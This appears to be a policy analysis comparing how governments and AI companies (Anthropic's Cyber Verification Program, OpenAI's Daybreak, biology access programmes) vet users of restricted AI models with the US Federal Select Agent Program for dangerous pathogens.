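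The government identified the May draft as its only record on the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. That looks weak, but a voluntary scheme may not need much authority, because officials can ask a company to cooperate without a statute and need one only to compel it. The legal dispute therefore depends, like the political one, on whether a developer can safely refuse, which is still unresolved. Congress could settle this by passing a law, but by early December it had not passed any of the bills on frontier models, such as the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under civilian control.

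### Owners and budgets

The order names an owner for some tasks and leaves others to "the Federal Government" or to nobody.

| Task | Who is responsible | What is known of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which models are covered | Director of the NSA | The order names no sum |
| Test a model during the 30 days | Reportedly, officials from several offices | The order names no sum |
| Select partners | The developer and the government, with ONCD clearing names | ONCD has pleaded "limited resources" in the records case |
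| Coordinate the repair of software flaws | Treasury, through Gold Eagle | Reporters have questioned the funding of its central computer system |
| Check how partners use a model | Nobody in the order | None |
| Hear from refused applicants | Nobody in the order | None |

The unpublished framework may fill some of these gaps. Developers host the models, so they can also monitor partners themselves. But everything in the order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the only cost it assigns to a specific department is that of publishing the order, which the Department of War must pay.

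ONCD said it would need more than 20 days to find and review the requested records, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing. This is weak evidence about vetting, because agencies often give that answer and different staff may handle records requests. Slow recruitment is a clearer sign of trouble. The order tells the government to expand cyber hiring through the US Tech Force, which had recruited 10 people in total by June, six months after its launch, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

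Vetting partners wouldn't take a large staff, but ONCD would need that staff at short notice. Suppose it spends half a day on each proposed partner and must finish within the 30-day review, which has about 21 working days.

- 100 partners, roughly the number Commerce approved for Mythos 5 in June: 50 working days, or between two and three reviewers
- 500 partners: 250 working days, or about 12 reviewers

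Two developers launching in the same month would double these numbers, and in a quiet month the reviewers would have little to do. ONCD could use fewer people if it relied on the developers' own checks, but it would then add little beyond its approval.

Another weakness of Gold Eagle is that it relies on a law that could expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and disclosure requests, which is partly why they share information about flaws through Gold Eagle. The act lapsed for six weeks in 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A senior official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend the act, but only to 11 December. A company's lawyers might reasonably hesitate to approve sharing details of an unpatched flaw when Congress renews the protection only a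 few months at a time.

### What a refused applicant can do

Membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, but companies have had no public explanation of how to join. If ONCD works from developers' customer lists, the best way to join is probably to ask the developer. A company that isn't yet a customer, or that competes with the developer, would then be at a disadvantage. Foreign governments don't know whether they can qualify either, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

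A firm that writes scheduling software for hospitals might ask a developer for access to a new model to check its code for flaws, and learn that it is not on the list. The developer may never have proposed the firm, or ONCD may have removed it, and the firm has no reliable way to find out which. The firm also can't show that it qualifies, because no one has published criteria for inclusion.

The order says it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so the firm can't sue for breach of it. The firm could sue under another law, but it would first have to prove that a government official made the decision, and the White House says it doesn't approve releases. The firm's realistic options are to ask the developer to propose it next time, wait for the public release or use another model.

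Many applicants will be able to tolerate the wait, because the partner period is supposed to end when the model goes public, whereas exclusion from RSICC's nuclear codes can last for years. If partners find and patch flaws in widely used programs, the hospital firm benefits without being on the list. But no partner is likely to check the firm's own scheduling software. The firm would get the model on release day, at the same time as any attacker, with the flaws in that software still unpatched. A security company left off the list would also fall weeks behind competitors that were on it.

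### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The case for keeping the classified test secret is strong. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just under the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack the NSA fears most.

There are also good reasons not to publish the partners' names. Thieves could use a list of who has access to an unreleased model to find accounts to steal. If the list covered most large banks, attackers could also see which ones were missing. Developers regard their customer lists as trade secrets and might stop sending them if the government published them. Because the scheme is voluntary, the government could not make them continue.

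These arguments are much weaker for the framework, because the order classifies the test but not the framework. A White House official seemed to accept this in August, saying the government need not "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they are unclassified, as TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports. Yet in October the government cited national security among its grounds for withholding all seven pages, and wrote that unauthorised disclosure of the protected material could cause "grave damage". Officials may have classified part of the text in the meantime, or it may quote from the test. But they had already shown the document to several companies, and it is hard to believe that every line would help an enemy.

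Secrecy denies applicants a fair chance to qualify and prevents outsiders from checking the government's work. Without knowing the criteria and the number of refusals, they cannot estimate how many applicants were wrongly admitted or excluded, or tell whether officials favour their friends. The senators add that customers who cannot predict when they will have access may turn to Chinese models. That seems more likely for a business choosing a long-term supplier than for one facing a few weeks' delay.

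The government could publish a good deal without exposing the test or the partners. The nuclear software centre RSICC publishes its fees, its country rules and what a statement of use must contain, without having to name its customers. ONCD could publish the criteria for partners, which official decides, how many organisations were cleared and refused for each model, and an address for complaints. A would-be thief would learn almost nothing from this, but the hospital software firm would at least know where to apply and whom to ask about a refusal.

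## Screening run by AI companies

Most organisations that want a restricted AI model apply to the company that made it and never deal with the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI both run admission programmes for computer security work and smaller ones for biology. Approved users often get the public model with fewer safeguards. That is still how Claude Mythos 5.2 differs from the public version, Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The difference matters a great deal to security staff because, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work.

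### Anthropic: from invitations to applications

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic gave them access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cyber security agency were also admitted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

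Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's members by how much damage an attack on their code could do. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). This was a sensible way to pick the first 200, because a flaw in a widely used operating system matters more than one in a scheduling program. But Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, and Glasswing reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

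In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications. The programme has three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it allows | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
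| Main checks | Identity or business registration, description of the work | Also evidence of an established testing team | Also authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A firm that tests clients' defences can qualify for Red Team Access with a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Reviewers can look up either one in a registry without trusting the applicant. The security requirements are easier to fake, because organisations only attest that they meet them. For example, an applicant for Red Team Access declares that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices.

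Anthropic keeps members' data by default, for 30 days for Mythos, to check for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its developer platform enforces the user limits automatically, and an organisation with too many users loses access in every workspace until it removes some. The company's programme pages don't give the number of members.

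Glasswing's members moved directly into Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A new applicant to that tier has to show that it is authorized to test critical systems and that the tier below blocks its work. The early members qualified under a different test, the importance of their code, which does little to show whether they need the most dangerous techniques.

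### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and Red adds models trained specifically for security research. By September 2026, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device used at sign-in to prove that the account holder is present. The key keeps out a thief who has only the password and makes sharing an account less convenient. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. Organisations seeking Red go through stricter verification. The newest model, which OpenAI launched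 in November with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, requires separate approval and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

The gap between the tiers is enormous for the riskiest requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models complete requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing authentication:

- GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards: 1.5%
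- The same model with Blue access: 2.0%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber, available with Red access: 95.0%

OpenAI wrote the test around requests its general models tend to refuse, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. The results suggest that an attacker wrongly admitted to Blue gets little extra help with these techniques, while one admitted to Red gets nearly everything the model can do. OpenAI should therefore have its most careful reviewers screen applicants for Red.

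A user can lose Blue access by turning off the required account security or removing the key. The notice identifies the problem, but the user must verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it.

People have also lost access because of OpenAI's own mistakes. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, the company removed the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised and invited their owners to apply again under the current rules. It didn't say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed. Any eligible users who lost their accounts might not get access back.

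### Programmes for biology

In biology, both companies rely more heavily on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to prove its identity and describe research that fits its mission. The organisation must also appoint someone to watch for insider threats and oversee access, and it must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. This arrangement resembles the sponsorship scheme that Feldman and colleagues proposed.

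OpenAI has a separate admission process for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. IT Brief UK reported that the company first offered the model only to qualified US businesses, after checks that included their intended use and governance. In June 2026, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, according to *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026).

Anthropic started later and more cautiously. In August 2026 its Fable models still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, which left biologists with the less capable Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Anthropic was then setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the programme as invite-only in September. By December researchers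 could apply. Neither company's biology pages give membership numbers, so it is hard to tell whether these are working programmes or pilots.

### Deciding at each request

Wybitul proposed a finer system in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025). The dilemma arises because a model that sees only the question can't tell a harmless purpose from a harmful one. Under the proposal:

1. The provider verifies users' credentials, such as their employer.
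2. It defines risk categories for answers, such as advanced virology, and the credentials each one requires.
3. At each request, a classifier works out which category the answer belongs to, and the system releases the answer only if the user's credentials match.

A verified virologist could then get an answer about viral genetics that the system withholds from an anonymous user, but the system would still refuse to help the virologist attack a computer network. Wybitul suggested building the classifier into the model as small modules, because a separate, weaker monitor might not understand the stronger model's output. The design was theoretical, and the paper left open how to verify users and how to define the categories.

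The companies' programmes show that providers can already match credentials to two or three broad categories. Anthropic loosens its cyber safeguards for approved security staff but keeps its biology safeguards in place. OpenAI's customers can switch Daybreak on for a particular request and leave it off for the rest.

Finer categories would need a very accurate classifier, particularly now that models work as agents. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to finish a harmless task, and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of steps, independently of one another. The chance of at least one interruption is:

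1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = about 18%

With an error rate of 1%, it is about 87%. Real errors would cluster in tasks that look like hacking, so most users would meet fewer errors than this figure implies, and security staff would meet more. Both companies warn approved users that they may still meet blocks on permitted work. A system that judges one request at a time can also miss a harmful pattern that shows only across many requests, so the provider would still need the longer-term monitoring these programmes use.

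Verification is also harder at scale than the title suggests. If 200,000 organisations applied and each review took half a day, the reviews would take about 480 people a full year. Anthropic is already missing its two-week target for Red Team Access because of high demand. It can decide on Defense Access in two days, presumably because it asks for much less evidence.

The proposal would probably reduce pointless refusals and make anonymous misuse harder, but it would not be a complete solution. Even perfect verification would not reveal a user's purpose, so a real virologist who intended harm would pass every check.

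### Bans by ownership and region

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended its regional restrictions to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve, such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore was now barred even though Anthropic served Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such customers to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to advance military projects or competing AI.

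Anthropic's ban resembles the Affiliates Rule, which the US government suspended during trade talks. Anthropic didn't have to weigh a trade deal, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue.

Enforcing an ownership rule depends on accurate information about who owns a company, but Anthropic can't compel a foreign registry or bank to hand over records. It can only ask questions and refuse anyone whose answers don't satisfy it. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, but its help pages don't list the excluded countries or explain why it excludes them.

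### Fraudulent accounts and copied models

The bans have not kept determined companies out. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train their own models on them.

| Developer | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
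| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

Together these come to more than 16 million exchanges, or just under 700 per account on average. A busy programmer could make that many, so a per-account limit strict enough to stop the copying would also stop many honest customers. The same month, Google disclosed a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini model.

Anthropic's figures include only what it detected, and outsiders can't check them against its logs. The company also competes with the developers it accused and has campaigned for tighter controls on chip sales to China. But it had little reason to exaggerate how many frauds got past its own defences.

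The figures are strong evidence that terms of service and regional blocks alone don't stop a well-funded company. They are much weaker evidence about Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program, because the announcement concerned Claude accounts in general, not ones that had passed those programmes' checks. Getting 24,000 accounts would be much harder if each needed a passport, a selfie and a physical key. But checking every customer that way would create the same difficulty Anthropic faced with the June order.

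### Who is left out

A small security firm without an accreditation can get into Anthropic's Red Team tier only if its business registration is at least a year old, it has at least two testers with recognised certificates, and it supplies a client reference or other proof of recent work. A talented tester who has just started a one-person firm therefore can't qualify this way. Independent researchers who hunt for flaws for rewards can't get into either company's higher tiers by applying as individuals.

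OpenAI offers a special GPT-Rosalind plan for laboratories at US universities, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Laboratories elsewhere must get access through their institution's agreement with OpenAI or another approved route, which favours universities that can afford an agreement.

Anthropic says it may refuse an organisation if it can't confirm who the applicant is, or if the applicant's main business isn't defence against attacks. It also considers whether local law could force the applicant to hand over its access, and how likely someone is to divert that access. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest security team in a country with intrusive laws can't do anything about them.

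Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might repurpose the tools. OpenAI, however, counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. Anthropic could therefore reject a contractor that OpenAI accepts. Neither company publishes its refusals, so outsiders cannot judge which is right.

OpenAI has done more about cost. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for water utilities, community banks and other poorly funded defenders, starting in the United States. It also lets selected security companies build its cyber models into their products, as OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes. A rural hospital could benefit from those products without applying for access itself.

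Anthropic allows something similar with tighter limits. In an approved managed service, the security firm's staff run the model and give the client only finished work, such as a report, and not the raw output. This reduces leakage but makes small organisations depend on the firms that were admitted.

Admission is valuable to cybersecurity firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage. Elisity, which sells network security products, advertised itself as the first company in its niche to announce that Anthropic had verified it. If customers treat verification as a sign of quality, a competitor that was refused loses business even when its products are just as good.

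### A company or an agency as gatekeeper

A company that hosts a model can see what approved users ask it to do, except for some customers whose data it has agreed not to keep. Anthropic can therefore compare a customer's requests with the work described in the application, and act the same day if they don't match. A BIS officer counting chips has no comparable view of how the chips are used.

Companies can also decide faster. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is far shorter than the usual wait for a BIS licence, although Specialized Access, which has no target, might be a fairer comparison. Companies can change their rules quickly too. Anthropic rebuilt its programme from one level of access to three within six months of launching Glasswing.

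A company that screens its own customers has commercial reasons to be both lenient and cautious. Each customer it admits brings revenue, and large customers can most easily make their case, but a misuse scandal would damage the company. It may also have to decide whether to admit a competitor. Anthropic will sometimes turn away money for a stated security reason, as it did with Chinese revenue, and it included Google, a rival developer, among Glasswing's first partners. But Google is also an Anthropic investor, so a smaller rival might not get the same treatment.

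Refused applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but the same company decides again. OpenAI's applicants may not even learn which check they failed. A government agency can be just as secretive, as the White House has shown with its framework, but courts and legislators can force it to give reasons. A customer generally has only the contract, which in these programmes favours the company.

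Companies also can't prosecute. Anthropic could close the 24,000 accounts, publish its accusations and sue if it found a defendant within a court's jurisdiction, but it couldn't search an office or force a bank to name who had paid for the accounts.

In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be the best host for large security projects like Glasswing. It didn't propose that this body decide who is admitted. A body that did could hear appeals without having a sales target to meet, but it would still need the companies' logs to tell whether an approved user had kept to the declared purpose.

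## Dangerous pathogens and the biological AI models compared with them

The biology programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic rely on institutions to take responsibility for their researchers. The US government has run a similar system for dangerous pathogens since 2003, the Federal Select Agent Program. It registers laboratories that hold any of 63 pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and clears each person who handles them. These agents include the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in *Protecting Public Health Through Regulations, Inspections, and Monitoring* (2026). The CDC oversees agents that threaten people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, oversees those that threaten animals and crops.

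Congress passed the first rules in 1996, after someone illegally obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Those rules covered only transfers, so a laboratory that already had the bacteria could keep them without registering. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession and use and restricted who could have access, as GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) recounts.

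### One laboratory's path through the rules

Suppose a university wants to develop a vaccine against tularemia, a potentially fatal infection. The bacterium that causes it is in Tier 1, the group of select agents that the government thinks an attacker could use to do the most harm. The university's application lists the bacterium, the planned work, the rooms and every person who will have access. The university also writes security and safety plans and appoints a "responsible official", who must make sure everyone follows the rules.

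The FBI searches its records on each person for facts that disqualify them by law, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country, but doesn't judge their motives. Each person's approval lasts three years. Inspectors then visit the laboratory before the programme issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years. The university needs separate permission to bring in the bacteria, add a room or change its research aims.

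A laboratory can expect a full inspection every three years and at least one other in between. One or two inspectors can inspect a simple laboratory in a day, while a large one can take a team of ten a couple of weeks. The inspectors check locks, training records and ventilation, and count vials.

If the records list 40 vials and the freezer holds 39, the university must report a loss immediately, and the programme notifies the FBI. A researcher may have used up the vial and forgotten to record it. If inspectors find wider problems, the university can agree to a corrective action plan with deadlines. If it refuses, it has 30 days to fix the problems or risk losing its registration. Investigators in the two parent departments can also fine a laboratory up to $500,000 per violation and an individual up to $250,000. Criminal cases go to the FBI and can lead to five years in prison.

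### People, inspections and money

These figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024.

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered laboratories at year end | 230 |
| People cleared at year end | 8,902 |
| Approvals during the year, including renewals | 4,210 |
| People refused | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
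| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

The programme refused 18 people, about one for every 234 it approved. Seven of them were in the country unlawfully and six had serious convictions. Four people appealed and none succeeded, which is unsurprising because the grounds for refusal are facts on record, and an appeal helps mainly if the record is wrong. People who know they would fail have little reason to apply, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that the check is useless.

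Most of the incidents were less alarming than the totals suggest. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, and in the ninth the missing pathogen was found. A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, such as a needle prick or a bite from an infected animal. Unregistered laboratories, such as those that test patients' samples without knowing what is in them, reported 190 of the 273 releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment. Nobody fell ill. These pathogens also occur in nature, so people outside the regime regularly encounter them.

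The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Experts told GAO that an insider could take a little material from a vial and grow more elsewhere without the inventory revealing the theft. Inspectors still spent a lot of time counting vials, and some laboratories complained that they also had to change nicknames to match registered names, such as "Rob" to "Robert".

The annual report has no section on staff or money. GAO put the programme's budget at about $26.5 million in fiscal 2016, of which CDC had $21 million, and counted 62 inspector posts in 2017, seven of them vacant. Combining those figures with the 2024 totals gives rough ratios:

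- Inspections per inspector: 196 ÷ 62 = about 3 a year
- Cost per cleared person: $26.5 million ÷ 8,902 = about $3,000 a year
- Cost per laboratory: $26.5 million ÷ 230 = about $115,000 a year

US consumer prices rose by roughly 30% between 2016 and 2024, so if the budget kept pace, the cost per person would be closer to $3,900. The programme carries out about three inspections a year for each inspector, but inspectors work in teams. If the average team had four members, each inspector would join about 13 inspections a year. Inspectors also write the reports and handle changes to registrations, and the programme reviewed and approved 960 of these changes in 2024. In 2017 APHIS inspectors said they generally spent half to three-quarters of their time travelling.

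These ratios leave out the FBI's work and what the laboratories spend on guards, locks, training and responsible officials, so the full cost of keeping one person cleared is probably several times higher.

### The anthrax letters and the insider

In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had died of an overdose in 2008, after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him, so the case never went to trial.

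The scientific evidence against Ivins was weaker than the department suggested. The FBI had traced the spores to a flask at Fort Detrick by comparing mutations. The National Research Council, which reviewed the science at the FBI's request, found the results consistent with that origin but not proof of it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently. The reviewers did not assess the rest of the investigation, which included more than 10,000 witness interviews, and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

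If the department was right, the vetting staff missed warnings that were easy to find. A court-ordered panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, found that Ivins already had a long psychiatric history when the laboratory hired him in 1980, according to CBS News' *Panel*. He left it off his annual medical forms. But he gave background investigators the name of a psychiatrist he had seen, whom they never interviewed, and signed waivers that would have let them read his records. In his last months at the laboratory, colleagues saw his condition worsen and didn't report it.

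The panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him, but its members knew who he was when they read his file, and hindsight may have influenced them. If one in ten of the 8,902 people now cleared had a psychiatric history, barring everyone with such a history would remove about 890 workers, nearly all of them harmless. It would also give staff a strong reason to avoid treatment or hide it. A better lesson is that investigators should follow up the specific leads an applicant gives them, and that colleagues need a safe way to report worrying behaviour.

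The FBI check that Congress introduced after the letters would probably have missed Ivins too. It can find a formal legal ruling on someone's mental health, but not a psychiatrist's notes. He kept his access to the anthrax strain used in the attacks until November 2007, more than four years into the programme, so he presumably passed the check. The Army also gave him a security clearance in 2004 and didn't require periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

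### Live anthrax sent out as dead

In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that its laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been mailing live anthrax by mistake, though nobody caught the disease. The laboratory had made 575 such shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world since 2004, according to GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018).

The staff at Dugway thought they had killed the anthrax spores. Dead anthrax isn't a select agent, so people could receive it without clearance. Better vetting of Dugway's staff would not have helped, because their mistake was about whether the spores were dead. Inspectors from the select agent programme were also unlikely to catch it, since the programme leaves laboratories to verify that their own procedures work. Some experts GAO consulted thought leaving this to laboratories may have contributed to accidents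 in 2014 and 2015.

Army investigators could not trace the shipments to a single failure and made 35 recommendations. By March 2018 the Defense Department reported that it had carried out 18 of them, and it had created an office to oversee safety and security across its laboratories. In an earlier report from 2016, also titled *High-Containment Laboratories*, GAO called for better guidance on proving that a method of killing pathogens works. The programme added requirements for such proof to its regulations in January 2017.

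Other lapses involved record-keeping rather than killing methods. In 2014 staff found decades-old vials of smallpox in a government storage room near Washington. Nobody had listed the vials, so an inventory check would not have flagged them.

### Agencies that inspect their own laboratories

CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that the programme regulates. To reduce the conflict of interest, they agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories and that CDC would lead inspections of the Department of Agriculture's. GAO found that APHIS had nevertheless led at least three inspections of Agriculture laboratories in 2015, including one of a laboratory that APHIS owned. APHIS officials said they had overlooked the relevant change to the agreement. That sounds more like carelessness than a cover-up, but a regulator that inspects its own colleagues needs a way to catch such mistakes.

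The evidence that the programme punishes federal laboratories more lightly is mixed. Between 2003 and 2016 it suspended or revoked ten registrations, one of which belonged to a federal laboratory. Federal laboratories made up 13% of registered laboratories in 2024, and that share has changed little since 2015, so one in ten is close to what even-handed enforcement would produce. Two incidents in 2014 at laboratories belonging to CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services, are stronger evidence of favouritism. The programme did not refer them to the department's inspector general, although it had referred other laboratories for similar failures to kill pathogens.

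No federal laboratory had ever paid a fine either. The inspector general reasoned, correctly, that the government would only be paying itself. Without fines, suspension is the main serious penalty for these laboratories, and an agency may hesitate to halt its own research.

Full separation would have drawbacks, because inspectors sometimes consult CDC and APHIS scientists about unfamiliar techniques. Some APHIS inspectors said they depended on CDC colleagues to fill gaps in their knowledge. Great Britain gives oversight to the Health and Safety Executive, an independent agency, while Canada and Switzerland have structures more like the American one. Laboratory owners can also be stricter than the regulator. In 2008 GAO found two laboratories with weak physical security that CDC had approved anyway, and three others with strong security because the federal agencies that owned or controlled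 them imposed extra rules.

CDC and APHIS began reforms quickly, adopting a joint procedure in December 2017 for deciding who leads each inspection. Their directors also began meeting every two weeks to check that staff follow it. In 2019 an outside review examined the programme's independence. The programme also began scheduling inspections by risk, scoring each laboratory on its size, pathogens and past violations. GAO has closed all 11 of its recommendations as implemented.

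The timing of inspection reports is better evidence of improvement than closed recommendations, which show that a procedure exists but not that it works. In 2016 about 27% of CDC's reports missed the 30-working-day target, and one took 224 working days. From 2022 to 2024 the whole programme met the target every time. In 2025 the rate fell to 88%, almost entirely because a lapse in government funding limited operations for 43 days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual summary.

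### Research that waited or stopped

Laboratories told GAO that the programme took from a couple of weeks to more than a year to approve changes to a registration. One said it had lost a grant because approval for the proposed research took over a year. This is a single account, and GAO didn't choose the group of 18 laboratories to be representative, but a laboratory could plausibly miss a grant deadline while waiting for an approval that had no time limit.

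New applicants can wait much longer. The Federal Select Agent Program approved seven registrations in 2024, one of which it had received in 2019. Another application from 2019 was withdrawn. Some of the delay may have come from building or repairing the laboratory rather than from the programme.

The number of registered laboratories fell from 276 at the end of 2016 to 230 in 2024, and 105 withdrew between 2015 and 2024. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents. A laboratory might say the same after giving up on the paperwork, so the decline could reflect a lack of interest or an excessive burden. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask scientists which projects they dropped and why. In the 2010 executive order that led to Tier 1, the government acknowledged that the cost and complexity of the rules could discourage legitimate research.

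### Proposals for biological AI models

Biological AI models can design proteins or predict what a change to a genome will do. This helps vaccine developers, but it might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, published a managed access framework by Carter and Butchello, who drew on interviews with more than 20 experts. Under the framework, the models' developers would vet users.

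Nobody has yet agreed which models the framework should cover. In February NTI said it would next define risk tiers for models and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access in practice. NTI doesn't appear to have published any results from such a platform, so the framework still rests on expert judgement. A useful trial would measure how many legitimate researchers gave up during vetting, how long approval took and how many false applicants got through.

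Dangerous pathogens are much easier to list than biological AI models. By law, officials must consider how severe a disease is, how it spreads and whether treatments exist, and they must review the list at least every two years. Pathogens change slowly enough for that schedule, and the list has gone from 66 entries in 2017 to 63 now. AI developers, by contrast, release new models within months, and the models' abilities depend on further training and on the other software that users connect to them.

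The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to control access to its own platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. CEPI says the platform would offer data and AI tools to researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers worldwide, with access tiered by how much harm each tool or dataset could do. CEPI would have the authority and the technical means to refuse people, but vetting users from dozens of countries would be difficult. The FBI can search American records for an American applicant, but it will know much less about someone at a vaccine company in Senegal or Indonesia. CEPI would probably have to rely on applicants' employers, some of which it would know only by name.

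Many university groups can't afford to host their own models. *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models*, an NTI presentation to the US National Academies, suggested that public funders such as the National Institutes of Health support shared hosting platforms. Staff at such a platform could vet a researcher once for many models, but anyone they wrongly admitted could use all of them.

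Another proposal, published in *Science*, would restrict the data used to train models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats it as complementary to NTI's framework. The proposal sorts pathogen data into five levels by how much they would help a model acquire dangerous abilities, with tighter controls at each level. This could hinder someone retraining an open model as well as someone building a new one. It works best for data that scientists have not yet produced, because people have already copied much of the public data.

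### What carries over from pathogens

Personal clearance carries over fairly well to biological models. A records check is cheap compared with inspections, and applicants can appeal the result. At the programme's 2024 refusal rate, checking 100,000 users of a biological model would exclude about 430 people, most of them for immigration or criminal reasons that are weak evidence of whether they would misuse biology.

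Institutional responsibility is more valuable because a university that could lose its registration has a reason to watch its staff, and the responsible official gives the government one person to call when something goes wrong. OpenAI's biology programme already requires a similar overseer, but ending the service is a weaker threat than a fine or prosecution. Supervision also failed at Fort Detrick, even though colleagues saw Ivins every day, and a university would find it even harder to notice a researcher misusing a model from home.

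Similarly to the Dugway shipments, a developer may leave dangerous data out of a model's training, decide that the model is safe and release it to everyone. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that the Arc Institute released for download in 2025, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals or plants, but someone who has those genomes could train it further. As with the supposedly dead spores, people outside the regime receive the model because its developer judged it safe, so someone who didn't build it should test that judgement before the release. The test matters more for a model than for spores, because the Defense Department could at least ask the 194 recipients to destroy what they had.

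Inspections and inventories work poorly for downloaded models, because a count of the approved copies doesn't include unapproved ones. For a hosted model, logs could provide better oversight than an inspection every year or two.

The greatest difference is that anyone can already download many biological models. A government that registers laboratories can make possession of anthrax a crime and expect few people to have any. If it banned possession of a popular open-weight model, thousands of harmless researchers would become offenders, and anyone planning an attack could still keep a copy on a memory stick. Restrictions make more sense for new models that are clearly more capable than the open ones, but they will help only until an open model catches up.

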